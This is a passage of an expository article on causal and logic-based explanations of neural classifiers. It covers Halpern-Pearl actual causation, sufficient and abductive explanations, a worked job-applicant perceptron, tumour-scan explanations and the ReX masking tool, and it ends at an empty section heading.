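# Causal and logic-based explanations of black-box neural networks

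## Neural classifiers, interventions and logical conditions

Causal and logic-based explanations are two ways to explain why a neural network gave a particular output. A neural network is a program that computes its output from its input using many numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The result often works well, but a person can learn almost nothing from a medical network's weights about why it labelled a particular scan "tumour". Causal explanations come from changing something and observing the output, while logic-based explanations come from proving that certain facts about the input allow only one output.

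Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. An author asks why the system rejected a paper. One answer is that it would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas. Another is that it rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font below 11 points. The first answer describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and the second describes a condition that guarantees rejection. Both can be true of the same paper only if cutting the formulas also brings it down to ten pages, so the two kinds of answer constrain each other.

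### From features to a class

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a classifier as a function over a fixed list of features, each with its own set of possible values. The features can be the pixels of an image, for example, or the entries on a loan application. Every combination of values is one possible input, and the function assigns each input a class from a finite list.

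A neural network computes this function in layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. Units in the hidden layers, between the input and output, then replace any negative result with zero. The output layer has one unit per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest value.

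The smallest networks, called perceptrons, have no hidden layer. A perceptron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The running example is a perceptron that screens job applicants on three yes/no features: a degree, work experience and a reference. The weights are 2, 1 and 1 and the bias is −3, so the network accepts an applicant exactly when 2 × degree + experience + reference is at least 3.

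| Degree | Experience | Reference | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | accept |

The decision to explain is the one in the last row. This applicant has all three features, written (1,1,1), and the network accepts.

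The table completely describes how this network behaves. Marques-Silva uses an even smaller network, with two inputs, whose table is that of the logical "or", so arithmetic on weights and statements in logic can describe exactly the same function. But each further yes/no feature doubles the number of rows. Thirty features give more than a billion rows, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each either shown or hidden, has 2 to the power 50,176 versions, which is too many to list. An explanation of a real network is therefore a claim about some range of inputs that nobody has listed in full, and checking it requires proof, search or sampling.

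### How much of the network is open to view

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a neural network. Someone with black-box access can run the network on chosen inputs and see its output, but not its weights, gradients or internal activations. The output may be only the name of the winning class. Grey-box access adds some information, typically the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. White-box access makes every layer visible. Networks used in health care are often proprietary, and outsiders then have only black-box access.

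The kinds of explanation available for a network depend largely on how much access the user has to it. Changing the input and rerunning the network requires only black-box access, a point that *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) makes about causal methods in general. Changing a unit inside the network requires more access. So does a proof, because logic-based methods assume that the model can be written explicitly as a function, as Kelly and Chockler (2025) observe in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. For example, a hospital that rents a diagnostic network over the internet can cover parts of a scan and rerun the network, but it has no formula to give a theorem prover.

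Most of the explanations that follow are local, meaning they concern one decision, such as the acceptance of (1,1,1). A global description, such as a set of if-then rules extracted from a network, covers the network's behaviour over many inputs. Nearly all the methods are also post hoc. They take a network that was trained without regard to explainability and try to explain it as it is.

### Causal models and interventions

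A claim that something caused an output is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Structural causal models make such claims precise. Each model consists of variables and an equation for each variable it is meant to explain. Factors outside the model determine the values of the other variables, and a context is one setting of those factors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. Four things come from outside: whether the gas is on tap (1 or 0), where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter (1 or 0) and whether there is meat on the grill (1 or 0). Three equations do the rest:

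- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

In one context, gas is available, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and meat is on the grill. The gas level and the flame are then both 3, and the meat is cooked to level 3, which means well done. The equations contain no loops, so we can solve them in order, and each context determines the value of every variable.

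An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low regardless of the gas. Flame = 1 replaces the equation for the flame, and recomputing the variables that depend on the flame gives rare meat. The gas level stays at 3, because effects run only from the right-hand side of an equation to the left. For this reason, Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. In their notation, [Flame ← 1](Meat cooked = 1) means "if someone set the flame to 1, the meat would be rare".

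Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which air pressure falls, the mercury in a barometer drops and a storm follows. Someone who sees the mercury drop has reason to expect a storm, but lowering the column by drawing mercury out of the tube doesn't change the weather. Training data contain many such correlations. Pixels in a photograph are correlated because the photograph shows real objects, yet covering one patch leaves every other pixel unchanged.

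Chockler and Kelly's group use that last fact to turn an image classifier into a simple causal model with two levels. The lower level has one variable for each pixel. The upper level has a single output variable whose equation is the network itself, so solving the equation means running the network. The applicant network fits the same pattern. Its three features take their values from the application form, and the output follows from their weighted sum. An intervention that sets experience to 0 overrides that entry and leaves the other two unchanged, which is equivalent to moving to another row of the table.

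Two assumptions keep the model this simple, and Chockler and Halpern (2024) state both precisely in *Explaining Image Classifiers*. First, the features must be causally independent, so that setting some of them never changes the others. Second, each combination of feature values must have a context that produces it. A context is then one possible input. Independence is easy to defend for pixels but harder to defend for applicants, whose references tend to come from past employers. Changing "degree" from 1 to 0 shows what the network would do with a different form, not what would have happened to the applicant without a university education. Modelling that would require equations linking the features.

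Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a model. This is a serious worry in economics or medicine, where the equations are open to dispute. The equation for a neural network's output is not in dispute, since anyone with access can run the network. But whoever builds the causal model must still choose the variables (single pixels or whole regions, for example) and the values that an intervention may give them.

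The oldest way to identify causes from interventions is the but-for test, which courts use. Under this test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) formalizes the test. In a given context, a variable's actual value is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and setting the variable to some other value makes the outcome false. Pressing the igniter is a but-for cause of the well-done steak because setting Igniter to 0 makes the flame 0 and leaves the meat raw.

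The but-for test concerns actual causes, which relate to particular events ("the faulty brakes caused this accident") rather than general patterns ("smoking causes lung cancer"). The theory of actual causation suits explanations of single network decisions because each decision is also a particular event. However, the but-for test misses a cause whenever a second one would have produced the same outcome without it. The Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation was developed largely to handle such cases.

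### Conditions that force an output

The logical approach starts from implication. "If A then B" is false only when A holds and B does not. The statement "if an applicant has no degree, the network rejects" is true for all inputs, because all four rows of the table with degree 0 end in rejection. "If an applicant has no experience, the network rejects" is false, because the network accepts (1,0,1).

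One row was enough to refute that second statement, because a claim about all inputs is false if it has a single counterexample. A claim that some input has a property needs only one example to be true. Denying one kind of claim gives a claim of the other kind, so a condition forces a class for all inputs exactly when no input meets the condition and receives a different class.

Kolárik and colleagues define a logical explanation of a class as a condition met by at least one input and only by inputs in the class. This definition allows some useless conditions. For example, a list of all the feature values of one input in the class always qualifies, but it covers only that input. People want a condition that restricts the input as little as possible while still guaranteeing the class.

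Researchers are therefore interested in minimal sets. A set is minimal for some purpose if it serves that purpose but would fail to do so if any member were removed. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. In an example adapted from Marques-Silva, a host has invited three dinner guests, the first of whom refuses to sit with the second or the third. The host can keep the peace by removing either the first guest or both the second and the third. Both choices are minimal, despite their different sizes, because keeping any of the removed guests would leave a conflict. A decision can likewise have several minimal explanations of different sizes, and a method that reports one has not ruled out the others.

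For the applicant network, reading the table answers any question about all inputs. For larger networks, the tool is a solver, a program that takes a formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that there are none. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to verify. A problem is co-NP-complete if it is among the hardest of the problems whose "no" answers are quick to verify. For example, one counterexample is enough to verify that a claim about all inputs is false.

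The solver looks for a counterexample. Kolárik and colleagues combine in one formula the arithmetic of the network, the permitted values of each feature, and the statement that some other class scores higher than the class in question. They then add the candidate condition. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, it has found an input that meets the condition but gets a different class. If it proves that there are no such values, every permitted input that meets the condition gets the class in question, including inputs that nobody has ever run. Abductive explanations, which have their own section below, are minimal sets of feature values that pass this check.

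Methods that sample inputs test some of those that meet a condition and generalize to the rest, without guaranteeing that the classifier treats them all the same way. Marques-Silva objects that the resulting explanations can be logically unsound, and cites one that fits both a refused loan application and an approved one. A refused applicant would learn little from it about the reason for the refusal.

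Barceló and colleagues show that checking whether given feature values force the output is co-NP-complete for networks with hidden layers, although it is quick for a perceptron like the one above. Deciding whether altering at most a given number of yes/no features can flip the output of such a network is also hard. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its "yes" answers are quick to verify. These results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that such problems are much easier in practice, and notes that solvers for yes/no formulas routinely handle millions of variables. Neural networks have so far proved more difficult. Kolárik and colleagues, writing four years later, still describe computation as the bottleneck that kept earlier logic-based methods from being used on realistic deep networks.

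The claims "these features caused the output" and "these features logically force the output" are both well defined for the accepted applicant, even before anyone identifies the features. Kelly and Chockler prove that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent in their setting for image classifiers, although the two claims appear to differ in meaning. The but-for test changes a feature and needs only one altered input to produce a different output, whereas a forcing claim keeps certain features fixed and requires every input that shares them to produce the same output. How far this equivalence extends depends on which inputs each claim covers and on what exactly counts as a cause when the but-for test fails.

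## Actual causes of a network's output

The usual example of a cause that fails the but-for test involves two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown her rock. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although most people would say that she broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

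Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 that handles this case, and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and Chockler and Halpern apply this modified version to image classifiers. A set of facts X = x, which may give the value of one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context under three conditions:

- AC1. X = x and the outcome both hold in that context.
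- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w](the outcome is false).
- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC1 limits causes to things that happened. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 extends the but-for test with a contingency W. The variables in W are held at their actual values while X changes. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

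### What the contingency repairs

A model with variables for only the two throws and the bottle can't separate the children, because they play identical parts in it. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

| Intervention | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
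|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy throws ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy throws ← 0, Billy hits ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we remove only Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's rock hits it. But Billy's rock never actually hit the intact bottle, so AC2 lets us hold "Billy hits" at 0. Removing Suzy's throw then leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because the bottle would depend on it only if we set "Suzy hits" to 0, and AC2 lets us hold variables only at their actual values, which for "Suzy hits" is 1.

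Chockler and Halpern's retelling appears to contain two slips. They print the equation for Billy's hit as "Billy throws and Billy does not hit", which makes the variable depend on itself, and they hold Billy's throw at 0, although he did throw. Halpern's 2015 paper has the version above.

Holding a variable fixed is useful beyond the example with rocks. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, defend it with a loan decision that depends on an applicant's gender in two ways, through salary and through a prejudice about who repays. Someone who accepts the influence of salary but not the prejudice can isolate the path through salary by holding the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value and changing their gender.

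### The causes of one decision

The two-level model from the previous section, in which outside factors determine the features and the features determine the output, is enough for the applicant network. The contingency makes no difference in this model, because holding a feature at its actual value matters only if the intervention would otherwise have changed it, and changing one independent feature never changes another. The actual causes of the output are therefore the minimal sets of features that someone could change to get a different output.

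The applicant (1,1,1) is accepted because the weighted sum is 4 and the threshold is 3. Setting degree to 0 lowers the sum to 2, and the network rejects the applicant, so {degree} is an actual cause. Setting only experience or only reference to 0 leaves the sum at 3, which is still enough for acceptance. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 2 and leads to a rejection, so {experience, reference} is also an actual cause. There are no others, because any set of features that can reverse the decision contains one of these two sets.

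Experience is only part of a cause here. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions it would be a cause by itself, because they allow contingencies that never happened. If the applicant had no reference, experience would be decisive. Halpern dropped such contingencies because they made too many things count as causes. In one of his examples, a lamp lights when at least two of three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, are in the same position. Two switches are at −1 and the third is at 1. Under the older definitions, but not the modified one, the third switch is also a cause of the light, because it would have mattered if one of the others had been in a different position.

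### Explanations over a set of contexts

From the actual causes, the applicant can see which changes would have reversed the decision, but not which of her qualifications were enough to secure it. Halpern's definition of an explanation adds that second element. It is relative to a set K of contexts, which represents the situations that the person asking considers possible. X = x is an explanation of an outcome relative to K if:

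- EX1. (a) In every context in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of the outcome. (b) In every context in K, setting X to x produces the outcome.
- EX2. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX1.
- EX3. X = x and the outcome both hold in at least one context in K.

Let K contain all eight possible applicants. When degree and experience are both 1, the sum is at least 3 whatever the reference, so EX1(b) holds. EX1(a) holds because the degree is a but-for cause of every acceptance. Neither feature is enough alone, because the network rejects (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). So {degree, experience} is an explanation, and {degree, reference} is one by the same reasoning. The pair {experience, reference} fails because the network rejects (0,1,1). A set can therefore be an actual cause of the acceptance without explaining it, or explain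 it without being an actual cause.

What counts as an explanation depends on K. If the employer considers only applicants with a reference, four contexts remain and {degree} alone is an explanation. Halpern and Pass call an explanation informative only if K contains a context where the outcome holds without X = x. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. His years of work in asbestos manufacturing explain nothing to a person who already knew about them.

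Few sets of pixels in a real image guarantee the class in every context, so Chockler and Halpern also use partial explanations, which need a probability for each context. A partial explanation X = x has goodness (α, β) if both of these hold:

- Among contexts where X = x and the outcome hold, the probability that some member of X = x is part of an actual cause is at least α.
- The probability that setting X to x produces the outcome is at least β.

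If all eight applicants are equally likely, the degree alone has goodness (1, 0.75), because it is a cause of every acceptance and three quarters of the applicants would be accepted if everyone had a degree. Experience alone has goodness (1, 0.5). For a picture of a cat, with all images equally likely, β for the pixels of the head is the share of all images that the network would label "cat" if the head were pasted onto them.

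### The dispute over three voters

Chockler and Halpern wrote partly in response to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020), which had already used α and β to compare methods of explaining classifiers. They object that Mothilal and colleagues cite Halpern's definition but change it. The main change is to EX1(a). Halpern requires one member of the explanation to belong to an actual cause, which may include other features, while Mothilal and colleagues require some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself.

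Suppose three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A's vote guarantees victory, so it seems a good explanation of the result. But when all three vote, the result changes only if all three votes change, so the only actual cause is {A, B, C}. A's vote is part of that cause, which satisfies Halpern's requirement. No subset of {A} is a cause, though, so under the stricter requirement only the three votes together are an explanation. Chockler and Halpern think the same would happen with images. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws, but the stricter requirement would accept only the combination of all such parts.

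The objection is right about but-for causes, but it doesn't fit the definition that Mothilal and colleagues printed, which lets the other features take values they did not actually have. If B and C had abstained, A's vote would have decided the election, so A's vote meets the definition. Mothilal and colleagues also count each of the three features as an actual cause in their own worked example, a classifier with weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, which makes exactly the same decisions as the applicant network. Chockler and Halpern regard the use of non-actual values as an oversight, mitigated by Mothilal and colleagues' focus on but-for causes in practice. With all eight voting patterns equally likely, A's vote is a but-for cause in only one of the four patterns that include it, so α is 0.25, compared with 1 under Halpern's definition.

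The but-for measure was still useful. Mothilal and colleagues applied it to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score each feature's importance. On an income dataset and a credit dataset, they found more ways to reverse a decision by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three.

### Why sufficiency is enough when features are independent

Checking EX1(a) takes a lot of work because it means finding actual causes in many contexts. Chockler and Halpern prove that this check is often unnecessary. Their result assumes that the features are independent, that every combination of their values occurs in some context, that the output depends on nothing else, and that some combination gives a different output. Under these assumptions, any minimal set of actual feature values that forces the output in all contexts contains part of an actual cause.

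The proof starts from the actual input and changes a minimal set of features, Y, to values that give a different output. Minimal here means that making only some of these changes would not alter the output.

1. Y must overlap with the explanation X. Otherwise every feature in X would keep its actual value, and those values force the original output.
2. Y is an actual cause. Changing it changes the output, which satisfies AC2, and no smaller part would do. Holding other features fixed can't help a smaller part succeed, because independent features stay where they are anyway.
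3. So some member of X belongs to an actual cause, as EX1(a) requires.

For the applicant, Y is either {degree} or {experience, reference}, and {degree, experience} overlaps with both. Step 1 requires the forcing claim to hold at the altered input, so the argument doesn't automatically extend to a restricted set K. Chockler and Halpern also see no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, where α and β may draw on different contexts.

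The theorem fails without independence. In the paper's counterexample, A copies B, C is 1 if either A or B is 1, and all three are currently 1. Setting A to 1 always makes C equal 1, yet A is not part of any actual cause. Changing A alone leaves C at 1 because B is still 1, while changing B alone also changes A and brings C to 0. B is therefore a cause by itself, and AC3 rules out any larger set that contains it. A later section covers linked features.

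### Explaining "no tumour"

A region of a brain scan can in principle justify a network's label of "tumour". It is harder to see what could justify "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition applies to both labels. Under this definition, an explanation of "no tumour" should be a set of pixels whose values make that label very likely, and at least one of them should belong to a minimal set of pixels that could be changed to produce "tumour".

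Taken literally, this can make a single dark pixel an excellent explanation of "no tumour", which no radiologist would accept. Suppose that one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, and take a dark pixel that would be light in some scan with a tumour. Setting it to dark yields "no tumour" about 999 times in a thousand because nearly every scan does, so β is about 0.999. α is also high, since lightening that pixel along with the right others typically produces "tumour".

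The problem comes from the range of inputs. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. If half of these scans show tumours, β for a single pixel drops to around one half. To reach the required level, an explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Another option is to restrict K to images in which everything outside the most suspicious regions is white or some other neutral colour. The explanation then concerns only those regions, much as a radiologist might point to the worrying spots and say why they are harmless.

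Knowledge of tumours can simplify the explanation further. Tumours appear light on these scans and have a minimum size, so a grid of small dark patches, spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them, would explain why the network found none. The same method wouldn't explain why a network finds no cat in a photograph, because cats come in many colours.

None of this work provided an algorithm. Computing an exact explanation is feasible only for tiny images, so tools such as ReX, the subject of the next section, rank pixels by importance and build an approximate explanation from the highest-ranked ones. There is no obvious ranking for the output "no tumour", because a tumour could be anywhere in the brain. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that no existing tool could explain an absence.

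Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, followed with an algorithm for tumour classifiers and discussed how it might extend to images in general. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, accept in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that explanations based on masking can be computed for negative scans, but find them less insightful because masking serves to locate a tumour and these scans have none. They instead ask what would have to be added to change the label. Their program finds the most similar scan that the network labels "tumour", takes the pixel values that explain that label, and shifts a small patch of the negative scan towards those values until its label flips.

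The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the networks had classified as negative. The method flipped 85% of the brain scans to positive while staying within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It flipped 67% of the skin images, at a looser limit of 0.48. Some of the negatives were real tumours that the network had missed. In these cases, a small edit that flips the classification shows an auditor how close the network came to detecting the tumour. The images have not yet been tested for usefulness to clinicians.

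Such an image shows one way to obtain "tumour", but it doesn't identify the pixels that rule a tumour out, which Chockler and Halpern also wanted. *What is Missing?* (2026) illustrates a related limit with a small trained network. Swapping a patch between images of two classes flips the prediction and singles out a green pixel, but doesn't show whether the network relies on the presence of green, its absence, or both.

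### Rival accounts of causation

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful. Much of the debate consists of examples where a definition gives an odd result. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), an early reply, adds a theory of what is normal to the equations. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup that nobody has poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause of the drinker's survival. Taking normality into account can rule out this result, because it depends on imagining a poisoning that is no more normal than what actually happened.

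A harsher objection uses the equations from the failed version of the theorem, in which A copies B and either is enough for C. Rosenberg and Glymour, whom Beckers (2021) quotes in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, imagine a gang leader who orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder. All of them shoot, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition only the leader is a cause of the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". By their account, Halpern accepts it. His remedy for similar cases is to add variables for the mechanism. In a two-person gang, if we add a variable for whether the leader alone shot and hold it at 0, removing the follower's shot saves the victim, so the follower is a cause. With independent features the problem doesn't arise in this form, since two independent shooters would each be part of the cause.

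Beckers offers a rival definition based on the older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Roughly, a fact is a cause if it guarantees the outcome together with some other actual facts, and replacing it with some alternative would remove that guarantee. For the applicant, the degree and experience together guarantee acceptance, but the degree without experience does not. Experience is therefore a cause by itself, and so are the degree and the reference. Beckers also proves that Halpern's modified definition fits the same pattern if "guarantees" means only "produces in the actual context", so the two definitions differ in how many situations a guarantee must cover.

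Beckers argues for the stronger guarantee partly on grounds of consistency. Suppose Y is 1 if X and D are both 1, or if A is 1, and that all four variables are 1. Under the modified definition, X is part of a cause of Y if D is set from outside the model or if A copies D, but not if D copies A. Under Beckers's definition, X is a cause in all three versions. This difference is serious for models with linked features, but it has no effect on a two-level network, where all features are set from outside the model.

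Another example does affect such networks. Five ranch hands vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four all disagree with the first, the first one's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. Changing both the second and third votes would make everyone stay, but changing either one alone would not. Under the modified definition, the third hand's vote to stay is therefore part of a cause of their going. Halpern again responds by adding variables, this time for which rule settled the vote, and only the first two votes remain as causes. That response is of little help to someone who has only black-box access to a network and doesn't know its internal rules.

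Under the rules as printed, Beckers's definition also seems to count the third vote as a cause, though he reports that it singles out the first two votes without extra variables. The first, third, fourth and fifth votes, as cast, also guarantee the round-up whatever the second vote is, and would no longer do so if the third vote changed.

Halpern and Pass instead question the dependence on equations. In their version, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A minimality condition replaces AC3. This definition needs only an account of what "if A had been false" means, not a causal model. One such account, by the philosopher David Lewis, looks at the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. The definition also allows causes that AC1 to AC3 can't express, including beliefs and statements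 with "or". Halpern and Pass prove that their definition agrees with AC1 to AC3 in causal models when C may only list the values of variables.

Applying the same restriction on C in Lewis's possible worlds can change what counts as a cause. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could disarm by entering a 100-digit code. He runs, and the bomb explodes. Under AC2, his running is a cause of the explosion because he could have entered the right code instead and prevented it. Under the new version, the answer depends on what he would have entered had he stayed, so if he doesn't know the code, his running is not a cause. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, but concede that AC2's answer is better for a one-digit code.

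AC2 is just as permissive about images. A set of pixels can qualify as a cause because one combination of replacement values changes the class, even if that combination is as hard to guess as Bob's code and looks unlike anything a camera would record. Methods that replace pixels with a fixed masking value avoid this by allowing only one alternative, but their results depend on which value they use.

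There is still no agreed definition of an actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four prominent versions of AC2 and notes that some researchers have stopped looking for a single correct account. The search algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) take the test for AC2 as an input, so users who prefer another definition can supply a different test.

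## Finding a small sufficient part of an image by masking

ReX is an open-source program that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient by itself for a network to give an image its original class. It replaces parts of the image with a fixed masking value, such as black, then runs the network and checks whether the class has changed, which requires only black-box access. Chockler and colleagues described the method in full in June 2026, in the same paper where they represent an image classifier as a two-level causal model.

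ReX's *Background information* traces the program back to DeepCover, from 2020. DeepCover masked pixels at random and ranked them with statistical fault localization, a debugging technique that ranks lines of code by how strongly they are associated with failed tests. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) replaced this ranking with one based on causal responsibility. They wanted to explain photographs in which the object is partly hidden, so that the important pixels may lie in separate places. ReX also uses a causal ranking, but it keeps DeepCover's final step, which reveals pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original class again.

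### One masked image instead of every image

Halpern's explanations must produce the outcome in every context in K. ReX uses a single context, in which the whole image is masked. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation in this sense if it meets two conditions:

- Revealing the set in the fully masked image restores the original class.
- Revealing any smaller part of the set does not.

If the masking value is 0, fully masking the applicant (1,1,1) gives (0,0,0), which the network rejects. The sufficient explanations are {degree, experience} and {degree, reference}, the same two pairs that explain her acceptance over all eight contexts. They are the same because the network is monotonic, so revealing more of her qualifications never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

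The masking value affects the explanation even in this small example. If it were 1, the fully masked form would be (1,1,1). The network would accept this form even though it contains no information about the applicant, so the only sufficient explanation would be the empty set.

Checking the first condition takes one run of the network. The second is much harder because it concerns every smaller part of the set. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set meets both conditions is co-NP-complete. ReX therefore only approximates the second condition, so its sets are always enough to restore the class but may contain pixels that aren't needed.

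### From four rectangles to a ranking

ReX finds such a set in seven steps:

1. It splits the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It runs the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible rectangle, and one of them is the original image, which leaves 14 to test.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility, which is a score between 0 and 1 for its share in producing the class.
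4. It takes a combination that keeps the class, splits its rectangles into four again and returns to step 2. By default, it follows only the combination with the smallest area.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. It then divides each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
6. It repeats steps 1 to 5 from 20 random starting partitions and averages the scores of each pixel.
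7. It starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels, beginning with the highest score, until the network gives the original class.

When the network needs two rectangles together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it splits the other, then swaps their roles. The visible rectangle gains no extra responsibility while the other is being split.

A single starting partition can be uninformative. If the object is in the middle of the image and each rectangle contains a quarter of it, all four may get the same score, and ReX has to start again from a different partition. Chockler and colleagues illustrate the effect of repetition with a photo of a bus with a person in front of its middle. The map of scores is crude after one partition. With more, it develops two peaks, one on each side of the person, and after 100 the higher peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre is enough for the label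 "bus", but the front tyre is enough only if a sliver of the rear one is visible too.

The method also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the rectangles with the highest scores. An important pixel surrounded by useless ones could break this assumption, because ReX might discard the whole rectangle early on. This is less likely in ordinary photos, where nearby pixels tend to show the same object. Chockler and colleagues accept that it can happen, especially in images altered to fool the network, but say they have not seen it in practice.

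The number of network runs is at most of the order of 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of parts in each split, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting partitions. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and the default settings, this is 16 × 50,176 × 20, or about 16 million, which is far fewer than the number of possible masked versions of the image. The bound assumes that ReX refines the image down to single pixels. ReX finishes in seconds because it follows one combination at a time and stops at 10 pixels.

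### Two scores for responsibility

Chockler and colleagues' definition of responsibility differs from their description of how to calculate it. They define a feature's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if no such explanation exists. Every feature of the accepted applicant belongs to a sufficient explanation of size two, so each has a responsibility of 1/2 by this definition.

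Their description of step 3 instead starts from the original input and looks for a masked version that leaves the feature visible and keeps the class, but would lose the class if the feature were masked too. The feature's score is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of features masked in such a version. Masking the degree alone leads to a rejection, so k is 0 and the degree scores 1. Masking experience changes the outcome only if the reference is already masked, so k is 1 and experience scores 1/2.

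| Feature | Smallest sufficient explanation containing it | Score by the definition | Other features to mask first | Score by the described procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | {degree, experience} or {degree, reference} | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Experience | {degree, experience} | 1/2 | reference | 1/2 |
| Reference | {degree, reference} | 1/2 | experience | 1/2 |

The definition's score depends on how few features someone must reveal on a blank form to obtain an acceptance, while the procedure's score depends on how few they must hide on the full form to lose it. The procedure's wording comes almost unchanged from the 2021 paper, where Chockler and colleagues used the older Halpern-Pearl definition and the procedure matched their account of responsibility. The pseudocode in the 2026 paper fits neither version. It omits the requirement that masking the feature changes the class, so it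 would give every part a score of 1.

The rest of the 2026 paper supports the definition. In one of its examples, the network needs two rectangles together, and each has a responsibility of 0.5. The procedure would give each a 1, because masking either one changes the class. The appendix derives the definition from Halpern's general account of responsibility, applied to the fully masked image. According to *resp_maps*, ReX's documentation for the part of the program that stores the scores, the program updates the scores from all the masked versions that keep the class, which is consistent with the definition. On the best reading, then, each of the applicant's features scores 1/2.

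A tie like this can make step 7 return more features than necessary. If the program happened to reveal experience and the reference first, it would still have to reveal the degree, and would return all three features when two are enough. The older score would rank the degree first, so the program would always stop at two. Such ties should be less common in images, where ReX averages over many partitions. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) adapts the program to yes/no formulas, under the name B-ReX.

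### How ReX compares with other tools

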